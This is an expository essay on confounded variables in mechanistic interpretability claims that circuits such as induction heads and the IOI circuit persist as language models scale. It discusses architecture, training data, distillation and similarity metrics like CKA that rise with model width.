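# Confounded variables in claims that internal mechanisms persist as models scale

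## What it means for a mechanism to persist as models grow

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. They look for the parts of a language model responsible for some behaviour and describe the algorithm, or mechanism, that those parts carry out. Most mechanisms described in detail come from small models, and the papers describing them often add that larger models contain the same mechanisms. This persistence claim is hard to test because a larger model usually differs from a smaller one in more than size. Its developer may also have changed the architecture, the training data, the length of training, or the tuning afterwards.

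### Transformers, heads and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms that later circuit work adopted. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers added.

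Each layer has attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions, followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small ordinary neural network), which processes each position separately. At position $i$, a head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head moves, and the weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much it attends to each position. To set these weights, the head computes a "query" at position $i$ and a "key" at each position it can attend to, and gives the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query. After the last layer, the model converts the final stream into a logit, a raw score, for every token that might come next.

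Induction heads are the best-known mechanism built from these parts. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Potter" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer, the previous-token head, has already recorded at each position which token came before it, so the stream at "Potter" contains a record of "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "Potter" and raises its logit as the next token. This takes two heads in different layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones. For larger models, where nobody could read the algorithm off the weights, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, switched to a behavioural definition. They fed a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the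 token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raised that token's logit (copying).

The other standard example is a larger mechanism. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper traced this behavior to 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other three classes are previous-token heads, "negative"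 name-movers that make the right answer less likely, and backup name-movers. Induction heads were named for predicting repeated tokens, but here they pass along a position.

A circuit is a set of components and connections, like this one, that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers have to intervene on the model, because a head can attend to all the right words and contribute nothing to the answer. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's output and sees how the model's behaviour changes. The crude version sets the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the output's average value. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who and keeps the grammar.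 In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies an internal activation from one run into the other. If patching in a head's output from "Mary gave a drink to" makes the model answer "John", the head carries information that the answer depends on.

Researchers test a whole circuit by knocking out the rest of the model. GPT-2 small favours the correct name by 3.56 logits on average, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the 26-head circuit alone keeps 87% of that difference. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads at once, the difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over, so an ablation with little effect does not show that a component was unused. They also searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, and found sets that produced a gap of up to 87% of the original difference. The IOI circuit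 is therefore an approximation even in the model where researchers know it best.

### Why researchers lean on the claim

Olsson and colleagues gave the persistence claim one of its most explicit statements. They analysed 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at prediction as it sees more of a text. They had ablations for small models without MLP blocks but none for the large models, so their sixth argument relied on continuity. Because the measurements look alike from small models to large ones, they argued, the simplest explanation is that the mechanisms are the same. They rated the evidence for large models as correlational and wrote that it "could be confounded". They also named a rival explanation, that larger models have more heads and so have room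 for other kinds of cooperation between heads that small models cannot support.

Researchers extrapolate anyway, mostly for practical reasons. The compute needed for circuit analysis grows quickly with model size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of its circuit search for lack of compute, and those are small by commercial standards. Circuit analysis also requires access to a model's internals, which the developers of the most capable systems seldom give to outsiders. So researchers study small open models in place of the ones they care about, and they still use GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it and the indirect object identification (IOI) task because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and there is existing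 literature to compare against.

Wang and colleagues defended the close study of one model by analogy with model organisms in biology, where studying one species closely helps explain others. Their first look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, was less encouraging. They again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

### The universality hypothesis

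The idea that mechanisms recur across models predates the work on language models. In *Zoom In*, a study of image classifiers, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three "speculative claims". The third, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. (A feature is a property of the input that some direction in the network's activations tracks.) They found neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four vision architectures, but called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features if universality held in its strongest sense. They would have to concentrate on a few important models, and hope that those stopped changing every year, if it was mostly false.

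Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share common principles, but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. To test which holds, they trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, as in adding hours on a clock. The algorithm they found turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and gets the answer from the product. Each group has a fixed set of basic ways to write its elements as matrices (for a clock, rotations at different speeds), and a network can use any selection of them. The networks consistently used this algorithm, but which matrix forms they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them varied with the random seed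 and the training settings. The researchers took this as support for the weak form and evidence against the strong one, and concluded that "interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behavior across networks".

Even the shared algorithm is disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a later analysis of networks trained on permutation groups found a different kind of circuit. According to the same paper, "universality" can refer to features, circuits or algorithms, and authors rarely distinguish them. Definitions have since diverged further. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reserves "strong" universality for convergence of the internal representations themselves and counts recurring features and circuits as support for the weak form. Under Chughtai and colleagues' definitions, the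 strong form asserts that the same features and circuits recur in every similarly trained model. The same result can therefore count as evidence for either form, depending on which definitions a paper uses.

These definitions also require that the models be trained in similar ways, a condition that persistence claims tend to omit. Chughtai and colleagues state it in those general terms, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) requires similar tasks, data distributions and techniques. A 100-million-parameter model from one laboratory and a 70-billion-parameter model from another may differ in all three, so strong universality could be true without applying to that pair.

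Researchers disagree about how much depends on universality. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a fundamental premise, without which the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. Olah and colleagues thought its failure would not be fatal, and Chughtai and colleagues argued that if universality is false, the field should shift towards automated methods that can interpret each important model directly. The milder view seems right, since researchers would lose the shortcut of studying small models but could still study large ones.

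### Five ways for two mechanisms to correspond

To claim that a mechanism persists as models grow, a researcher needs a criterion for when a component of a large model counts as the same mechanism as one in a small model. Heads can't be matched by name, because researchers name them by layer and number, and the number is arbitrary. If the same model is retrained from a different random start, there is no reason to expect head 2 of layer 4 to do what it did before. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which components of two models might correspond: function, development (when in training the component appears), position (where in the model it sits), relation (how it connects to other components) and configuration (what region or structure it occupies in the space of weights or activations). Trott treats function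 as the minimal standard and the other four as ways to make a claim of sameness more precise.

Olsson and colleagues' models supply a pair to try this on: a two-layer model and the 40-layer one.

On function, both qualify, since both contain heads that match prefixes and copy. The test has to cover both prefix matching and copying, because a few heads in the models with more than 16 layers match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they attend to. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns would wrongly count them as induction heads. Passing the full test still doesn't show how much the model depends on the head. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary transformers with models that gained layers during training and models that run some layers more than once. Ablating larger shares of the induction heads hurt learning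 from examples in the prompt more in these two designs than in ordinary transformers. If "function" means the head's effect on the model's behaviour, and not only its score on random tokens, the correspondence is a matter of degree.

Whether induction heads form at a similar point in training as models grow depends on how training progress is measured. Olsson and colleagues report that they form after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text in the full-scale models and about 1 to 3 billion in the small ones. These windows are close, given that size varied by a factor of a thousand among the full-scale models alone. But as a share of total training, the heads formed 10 to 30% of the way through for the small models, which trained on about 10 billion tokens, and perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through for the full-scale models. The timing for the 40-layer model is also coarse, because it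 is based on 14 saved copies, each from about twice as far into training as the one before.

Position is where the case is weakest. In a two-layer model the induction head has to be in the second layer, because it needs a previous-token head before it. In the 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues showed one induction head at layer 7, which helps with translation, and another at layer 21, which copies literally. Other models are no tidier:

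- In Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) located the strongest induction head in layer 15 and others in layers 4, 17 and 22.
- *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model whose attention computes keys and values from one compressed vector, and found all five of its induction heads in a single layer.
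- *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports scattered induction scores in one model family and concentrated ones in another.

Trott lists similar relative position as one piece of evidence that induction heads persist across models. That may hold for the strongest head in each model, but it does not fit these numbers well for induction heads in general. Trott's own experiment, on the simpler previous-token heads, found that they appear at consistent points in training but in much less consistent positions in the model.

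The relational axis produces the clearest split. The standard induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) confirmed that order in a two-layer model on an artificial task that single-layer models failed to solve. GPT-2 adds a code for each token's position to the residual stream, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second algorithm that uses this code. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position code. The induction head then shifts that code forward by one and attends to the resulting position. Because the two algorithms produce the same output through different connections between heads, the claim that "GPT-2 has induction heads too" is true on the functional axis but, for heads of this second kind, false on the relational one. This difference comes from how a model encodes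 position, not from its size. Olsson and colleagues' own models keep position out of the residual stream, so they cannot run the second algorithm.

Relations between attention heads can also change with size within one model family. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tracked changes in induction scores in two models from Pythia, a set of open models that share their training data. In the 14-million-parameter model, the scores moved by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened substantially while others strengthened, as if to compensate. Tigges and colleagues found name-mover and S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuits of every Pythia size they analysed, but no duplicate-token heads in the 160-million-parameter model.

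There is almost no evidence on the configurational axis. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, knew of no study that tests it for induction heads. The closest thing is a plot by Elhage and colleagues, who used the weight matrices of each head in a two-layer model to score how strongly the head matches identical tokens and how strongly it copies. All the induction heads fell in one extreme corner of the plot. The raw weights of the two-layer and the 40-layer model can't be compared directly because the matrices have different shapes (the residual stream is 768 numbers wide in one and 5,120 in the other). Summary scores like these could in principle be compared across the two models, but Olsson and colleagues could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP blocks.

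Which aspects of a mechanism must persist depends on what a researcher wants to do with the claim. If its function persists, that may be enough to predict that a larger model will repeat patterns from its context. Editing the larger model, or monitoring it at a particular spot, also requires the mechanism's position and wiring to persist, and the evidence for that is weaker.

### What a confounder is

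Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Size is one aspect of architecture. Any comparison between a small and a large model therefore compares all of these properties together, which becomes a problem when a researcher attributes the result to just one of them.

A researcher might find that ablating the induction heads of GPT-2 small ruins its performance on some task, while the same experiment on a 70-billion-parameter chat model from another company has almost no effect. This does not by itself show that the mechanism fails to survive scaling, because the models differ in more than size. GPT-2 small is a base model, one that has had only its initial training on general text, while the chat model was further trained to follow instructions. The chat model also learned from different and far more text, and it may encode position differently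 or use another attention design. Each of these differences is a candidate confounder, a variable that changes together with size and could itself explain the result. The company's name also changes with size here, but it is not a candidate confounder because it has no plausible effect on attention heads.

The opposite result would also be confounded. If the ablation ruined the chat model's performance too, the researcher would learn that the task depends on induction heads in both models, but could not conclude that size has no effect. Growth might have weakened that dependence while the extra training text restored it. To isolate the effect of size, the researcher would have to hold the other variables fixed or measure separately how much each one changes the result.

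## What else changes when model size changes

Trott writes a model instance as $m_{A,\theta,D}$, for its architecture, starting weights and training data. Isolating the effect of size would require two models that differ in size but otherwise share $A$, $\theta$ and $D$, and no such pair can exist. The larger model has more weights, so the two can't start from the same $\theta$ even if both runs use the same random seed. The developer also has to choose whether to add layers or widen them, and a mechanism may depend on one and not the other. For example, adding a second layer to a one-layer model makes standard induction heads possible, but widening the existing layer does not.

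Trott's notation leaves out the training procedure, which includes the learning rate, what the model learns to predict, and any later tuning. Developers change these with size too, and their technical reports show that comparing models even within a single family does not isolate the effect of size.

### Architecture within a family

Comparing models within a family may not hold everything but size fixed. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses "family" for models from one provider, which typically share features such as the pretraining method but "vary in key respects".

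Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Between the 9B and the 27B model, the number of attention heads per layer doubles from 16 to 32, and each head shrinks from 256 dimensions to 128. The number of layers rises only from 42 to 46. Most of the added parameters are in the MLP blocks, whose width grows from 8 to 16 times that of the residual stream. A researcher who counts induction heads in both models is comparing heads of different capacity, in networks that divide their parameters differently between attention and MLP blocks.

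A larger model can have fewer layers or narrower MLP blocks than a smaller one in the same series. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 36 layers for Alibaba's 3B model and 28 for the 7B. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which covers models with the same architecture, gives an MLP width of 18,944 at 7B and 13,824 at 14B. If a circuit that needs many layers were present in Qwen2.5-3B but absent from Qwen2.5-7B, the loss of eight layers would be as good an explanation as the gain in parameters.

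Attention design can also change with model size. In standard multi-head attention (MHA), every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. According to the first-generation report, *Gemma* (2024), the 7B model used MHA, while all eight heads in each layer of the 2B model shared one set, because Google's tests had shown that this works well at small scales. In the six dense models of the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), sharing increases with size, from two query heads per set in the smallest model to eight in the largest. In Qwen2.5, the number of query heads per set shows no trend. From the smallest model to the largest, it is 7, 6, 8, 7, 5, 5 and 8. An induction head finds its target by matching a query to a key, so sharing keys could plausibly affect which heads become induction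 heads.

The use of the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, can also change with model size. Qwen2.5 models up to 3B and Qwen3 models up to 4B reuse this matrix to turn the final residual stream into logits, while the larger models use a separate one. When the matrix is shared, a token's vector points in roughly the direction that raises its logit, which might make copying easier to learn. Embeddings also affect comparisons of model size. According to the parameter counts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), they make up 30% of the 1B model and 5% of the 27B model, excluding its vision encoder. Total parameter count therefore understates how much the rest of the network grows, since the total increases 27-fold while the part containing the attention heads and MLP blocks increases 37-fold.

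Gemma 3's smallest model also lacks the vision encoder that the three larger models have, and its context length is 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000. Google extended the larger models' context at the end of pretraining by rescaling their position encoding, so the difference in context length is already present in the base weights.

More variables change when models come from different families, because their tokenizers differ. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) compares three models of nominally the same size. LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B has over 150,000. Qwen2.5-7B has about 545 million weights in its input matrix and as many in its output matrix, compared with 131 million in each matrix for the other two. A name that is one token in one vocabulary may be two in another, which matters for a test like indirect object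 identification (IOI), where the answer should be a single token. Attention layers can also differ in how far back they attend. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so any head that copies directly from further back has to be in one of the remaining layers.

Newer families are, if anything, harder to compare. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers five models. The two smallest have extra embeddings for each layer, and they share cached keys and values in different proportions. The 12B model takes in raw image patches and audio without the separate encoders that Google used at other sizes. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters on each token. It is larger than the 12B model in total parameters but smaller in parameters used per token.

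### Training tokens and learning rate

The amount of training text may or may not vary with model size. The table shows each model's training tokens per parameter, again excluding vision encoders from the parameter count (B for billion, T for trillion).

| Series | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2.6B, 9.2B, 27B | 2T, 8T, 13T | 770, 870, 480 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2T, 4T, 12T, 14T | 2,000, 1,030, 1,020, 520 |
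| Qwen3, dense models | 0.6B to 32B | about 36T at every size | 60,000 falling to 1,100 |

Some of this confounding is arithmetic, so no experimenter can remove it. Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training tokens and $r = T/N$ the tokens per parameter. If a model is made $k$ times larger and $T$ stays fixed, $r$ falls by a factor of $k$. This happened in Qwen3, where the smallest dense model was trained on over 50 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. If $r$ stays fixed instead, $T$ has to rise by a factor of $k$. This happened almost exactly between Gemma 3's 4B and 12B models, where parameters and tokens both tripled. If training compute stays fixed, both $T$ and $r$ change. Compute is roughly proportional to $N \times T$, so $T$ falls by a factor of $k$ and $r$ by a factor of $k^2$.

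A researcher who trained models at every combination of $N$ and $T$ could estimate the effect of each with the other held fixed. But no amount of data gives three separate effects for size, tokens and their ratio, because $\log r = \log T - \log N$. So "the effect of size" is incomplete until the researcher says what stayed constant. Holding tokens equal seems the better default for testing whether a mechanism forms at all, at least for induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues saw appear after broadly similar amounts of text in small and large models. It is a worse default for a mechanism that forms only after a model has trained on many tokens relative to its size.

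The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size, the amount of text per step, pose a similar problem. The Qwen team trained dense models from 44 million to 14 billion parameters, on 0.8 to 600 billion tokens, to measure how the best learning rate and batch size depend on model size and data. It then set them separately for each Qwen3 model. Researchers who do the same let two more variables change with size, but if they use one learning rate throughout, at least some of the models will train at a rate that suits them badly.

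### Small models made from larger ones

Developers often build their small models out of their large ones, by two methods. Pruning removes parts of a trained network and keeps the rest. Distillation trains a small "student" model to match the predictions of a larger "teacher". In ordinary pretraining the target is the single token that actually came next. In Gemma 2's version, the student minimises

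$$-\sum_v p_v \log q_v,$$

where $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token $v$ as the next one, based on the text so far. If this happens during pretraining, it affects the base model and every tuned model made from it. If it happens only afterwards, the base model escapes.

| Small models | What they took from a larger model | Stage | Is the base model affected? |
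|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Weights from Llama 3.1 8B, predictions from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Pretraining | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Predictions from the 27B model | Pretraining | Yes |
| Gemma 3, every size | Predictions from a teacher | Pretraining and tuning | Yes |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B, and 30B-A3B | Responses and predictions from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | Tuning | No |

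The Llama 3.2 models are the extreme case. According to Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company cut both text models down from Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, then used distillation to recover the lost performance. Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, confirms this and reports up to 9 trillion tokens of pretraining. In Trott's terms, their $\theta$ is what remained of a finished model. If a circuit appears in both Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller model may have inherited it.

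In Gemma 2, the training method differs by model size. Google trained the 27B model from scratch, and Google's *Gemma explained* names it as the teacher of the two smaller models. Comparing the 9B and 27B base models therefore compares a student with its teacher. In Gemma 3, Google distilled every size from a teacher, so whether a model was distilled doesn't vary with size, although the size gap between student and teacher still does.

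Qwen3's base models are cleaner in this respect, but the tuned ones are not. Only the largest dense model and the largest mixture-of-experts model went through a four-stage process with reinforcement learning. The smaller ones learned to imitate those two, which took about a tenth of the computing time. Comparing tuned Qwen3-8B with tuned Qwen3-32B therefore also compares two tuning methods. The base models have a weaker link to other models through their training text. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5 models to clean up text from scanned documents and write trillions of tokens of synthetic data. All sizes share that text, so it can't explain a difference between them.

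Distillation can improve performance enough to be mistaken for an increase in model size. In one test, Google trained models of 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, with and without a 7B teacher. The teacher lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23 to 21, from 19 to 17, and from 17 to 15, respectively. The distilled 400-million-parameter model matched the 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, which is 2.5 times larger. Google did not examine the models' internal mechanisms, so the test does not show how much distillation changes them.

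### Two invented families

Suppose a researcher measures two model families at two sizes, scoring from 0 to 1 how strongly a mechanism appears in each model.

| | 1B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Family P | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Family Q | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A researcher who has only P-1B and Q-7B sees the score rise from 0.2 to 0.9 and may credit the whole 0.7 to size. In the full table, growing from 1B to 7B adds only 0.1 in either family. The other 0.6 comes from all the other differences between P and Q, including data, tokenizer and attention design. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has only Q-1B and P-7B would see the score fall from 0.8 to 0.3 and conclude that the mechanism fades as models grow.

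Measuring all four models gives the right sign and a fair estimate of the step from 1B to 7B. But the table doesn't show which difference between P and Q produced the 0.6, and the 0.1 includes the effects of anything else each developer changed along with size.

The example is also simpler than real data would be, because the score changes by the same amount with size in both families. If Q had gone from 0.8 down to 0.5, size would have raised the score in one family and lowered it in the other. There would then be no single effect of size to report, and an average over the two families would not describe either one.

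### Why success and failure carry different weight

Most persistence claims rest on varied replication, in which a researcher finds a mechanism in one model and looks for it in others that differ in many ways at once. If GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B both contain a mechanism, then their differences in size, training text, tokenizer, attention design and position encoding evidently weren't enough together to prevent it. The researcher can learn this without separating the effects of those differences. This makes varied replication more useful than a careful comparison of two near-identical networks for predicting whether the mechanism will be in the next model, which will also differ in many ways.

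Failing to find the mechanism in another model is much less informative than finding it. Unless the search missed something, a failure refutes the claim that every model has the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why this one lacks it. If the two models differ in seven respects, any one of them or any combination could be responsible, so there are $2^7 - 1 = 127$ candidate explanations, and "the mechanism does not survive scaling" is only one of them.

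Finding the same mechanism in a larger model supports the claim that it is general, but failing to find it doesn't show which difference between the models is responsible. I think this holds, with three exceptions among the cases where the mechanism is found.

Models from different developers still have a lot in common, above all their training text. If a mechanism formed only in models trained largely on web pages, it would still replicate in all Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, because they all train on large amounts of online text. Even twenty successful replications in these models would not show whether the mechanism depends on web text or forms with any training data. Trott makes the more general point that the models available to researchers reflect commercial and research interests and are not a representative sample of the models that could exist.

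Some replications are not independent because one model was derived from another. According to Meta, NVIDIA made Llama-Minitron 3.1 4B by pruning and distilling Llama 3.1 8B. A paper that reported the same circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Minitron 4B could claim three sizes and two developers, although two of the models began as cut-down copies of the third. The Llama 3.2 vision models are even closer to their source, because Meta added image-processing parts to existing Llama 3.1 text models and left the language weights unchanged while training those parts. Finding a text circuit again in one of them would be very little evidence that it is general. The number of separate pretraining runs from random weights is a better measure of independent replication than the number of models, but even that overstates independence when one model was distilled from another.

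Whether a test succeeds also depends on what the researcher counts as the same mechanism. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that write the output did not attend to the names. This is a success if the criterion is "a few heads write the answer" and a partial failure if it is "name-mover heads write the answer". A researcher who picks the criterion after seeing the second model can nearly always find one loose enough to fit both models. Choosing the criterion beforehand takes no extra work and restores most of the test's value.

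### What each design can identify

Comparing several sizes of one model family measures the joint effect of everything the developer changed between sizes. How useful this is depends on the family. Pythia uses the same training data at every size, which removes the largest confounder. In Gemma 2, the step from 9B to 27B also changes the head size and the training target. Among commercial models, the base models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B look like an unusually good pair. Both have 28 layers, 16 query heads, 8 key-value heads, a single embedding matrix and about 36 trillion training tokens, so the extra parameters must come from greater width. However, the learning rate, batch size and tokens per parameter still differ, and the less than threefold difference in size is a narrow range to extrapolate from.

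A matched pair holds size fixed and changes one other variable, so it can show how large a suspected confounder's effect is. Google built several while designing Gemma 2. Two 9B models, one with multi-head attention and one with grouped-query attention, averaged 50.3 and 50.8 on four benchmarks. A wide and a deep 9B model with the same number of parameters scored 50.8 and 52.0. A 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled from a teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also isolates distillation, by training students and undistilled baselines on equal numbers of tokens. It shows that the result of distillation depends on the teacher, and in one comparison a 3.8B teacher produced a better student than an 8B teacher did.

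These comparisons measured performance, and two models can score the same while computing the answer differently. The similar scores for MHA and GQA therefore don't show that attention design has no effect on a circuit. A matched pair also provides evidence only about models of that size. With one run per condition, the difference might come from the random seeds.

To learn whether a variable has the same effect at different sizes, a researcher needs a factorial experiment, which trains a model for every combination of settings. With two sizes and two attention designs that means four models. Writing $y$ for the mechanism's score, the quantity of interest is the interaction,

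$$(y_{\text{large, GQA}} - y_{\text{small, GQA}}) - (y_{\text{large, MHA}} - y_{\text{small, MHA}}).$$

If the interaction is zero, increasing model size changes the score equally under both designs. The table for families P and Q has the same layout and an interaction of zero, but "family" there stands for a bundle of variables, while a factorial experiment varies each one independently. A factorial experiment is the only method here that can fully separate the effects of several causes and their combinations, but the number of training runs rises steeply with the number of variables. Seven variables with two settings each take $2^7 = 128$ runs with one seed per combination, and nobody is likely to pay for that at the model sizes people most want to know about.

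Researchers can instead separate the variables statistically across existing models, which takes less compute than training new ones. Trott, Taylor and colleagues did this for a behaviour rather than an internal mechanism. They gave 41 open models from five families short stories in which someone moves an object, with or without its owner present, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two places where the owner might look for it. They then regressed accuracy on the logarithm of parameter count, the logarithm of training tokens, and whether the model was instruction-tuned. The regression explained 44% of the variance in accuracy. Only parameter count had a significant effect, with accuracy rising about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

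This result leaves open whether training tokens matter. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the Qwen2.5 report gives a single figure of 18 trillion for its whole series. Token count therefore varies mostly between families, which also differ in tokenizer, data mixture and architecture, and the regression had no term for family. It also had no term for distillation, although the sample includes Gemma 2 2B, a distilled model. Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the models they observed and say it is unclear what a representative sample would look like. A regression on circuit scores would have the same weaknesses, but it could still narrow the 127 explanations of a failed replication by showing which variables correlate with the failures across many models. Those correlations would indicate which matched pair of models to train first.

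## Measurements that shift with model size on their own

Matched pairs, factorial experiments and regressions all need scores that mean the same thing in small and large models, but the meaning of many scores in use changes with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several standard measures of similarity between networks rise with width (the number of dimensions in each activation vector) and number of layers, even if the networks have nothing in common. A researcher who plots such a score against model size can therefore mistake the effect of added width or layers for convergence between models.

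### Why wider models look more alike

To compare two models, a researcher feeds both the same $n$ inputs and records the activations at some layer of each. This gives a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $d_x$ columns and a table $Y$ with $n$ rows and $d_y$ columns. A popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is high when inputs that have similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. Its linear version is

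$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|C\|_F^2}{\|S_X\|_F\,\|S_Y\|_F}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n-1}X_c^\top Y_c,$$

where $X_c$ and $Y_c$ are the tables after subtracting each column's average. $C$ holds the covariance of every column of $X$ with every column of $Y$, $S_X$ and $S_Y$ hold the covariances within each model, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Suppose the two models are unrelated, and each has uncorrelated columns with variance 1. The true covariance between any column of $X$ and any column of $Y$ is then zero, but an estimate from $n$ inputs misses zero by a little, and the expected square of that miss is $1/(n-1)$. $C$ has $d_x d_y$ entries, so

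$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Squared errors can't cancel, so every extra column adds to the total. The denominator grows more slowly because $S_X$ and $S_Y$ are close to identity matrices, and a $d \times d$ identity matrix has norm $\sqrt{d}$. For two models of width $d$, the chance level of CKA is therefore about $(d^2/n)/d = d/n$.

With 10,000 inputs, that comes to 0.08 for two models of width 768 and 0.41 for two of width 4,096. The second figure is too high, because at that width sampling error also inflates the denominator. For normally distributed activations, the corrected value is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which gives 0.07 and 0.29. Even after the correction, two unrelated models of width 4,096 score about four times as high as two of width 768.

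Mutual $k$-nearest-neighbours avoids nearly all of this. For each input, the researcher lists the $k$ inputs with the closest vectors in each model and computes the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. If the models are unrelated, the second list is a random draw from the other $n-1$ inputs, so each neighbour on the first list has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being on it, regardless of the models' widths. With $k = 10$ and 10,000 inputs, the chance level is 0.001 for both pairs of models.

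Width also inflates CKA between models that do share something. Gröger and colleagues proved, for a simple mathematical model of partly shared signals, that CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed, whatever the true similarity. With enough independent dimensions, any two inputs are nearly at right angles in both models, so the two arrangements of inputs look the same.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the chance level depends on the effective number of dimensions, which can be far below the width. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured this number in 21 language models. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, both have vectors of 4,096 numbers. At the layer they examined, it took two directions to account for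 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. So 0.29 does not predict the chance level for any particular model of that width, and a researcher has to measure it for each pair.

### Why deeper models look more alike

Researchers seldom know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models give 1,024. The best of 1,024 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144.

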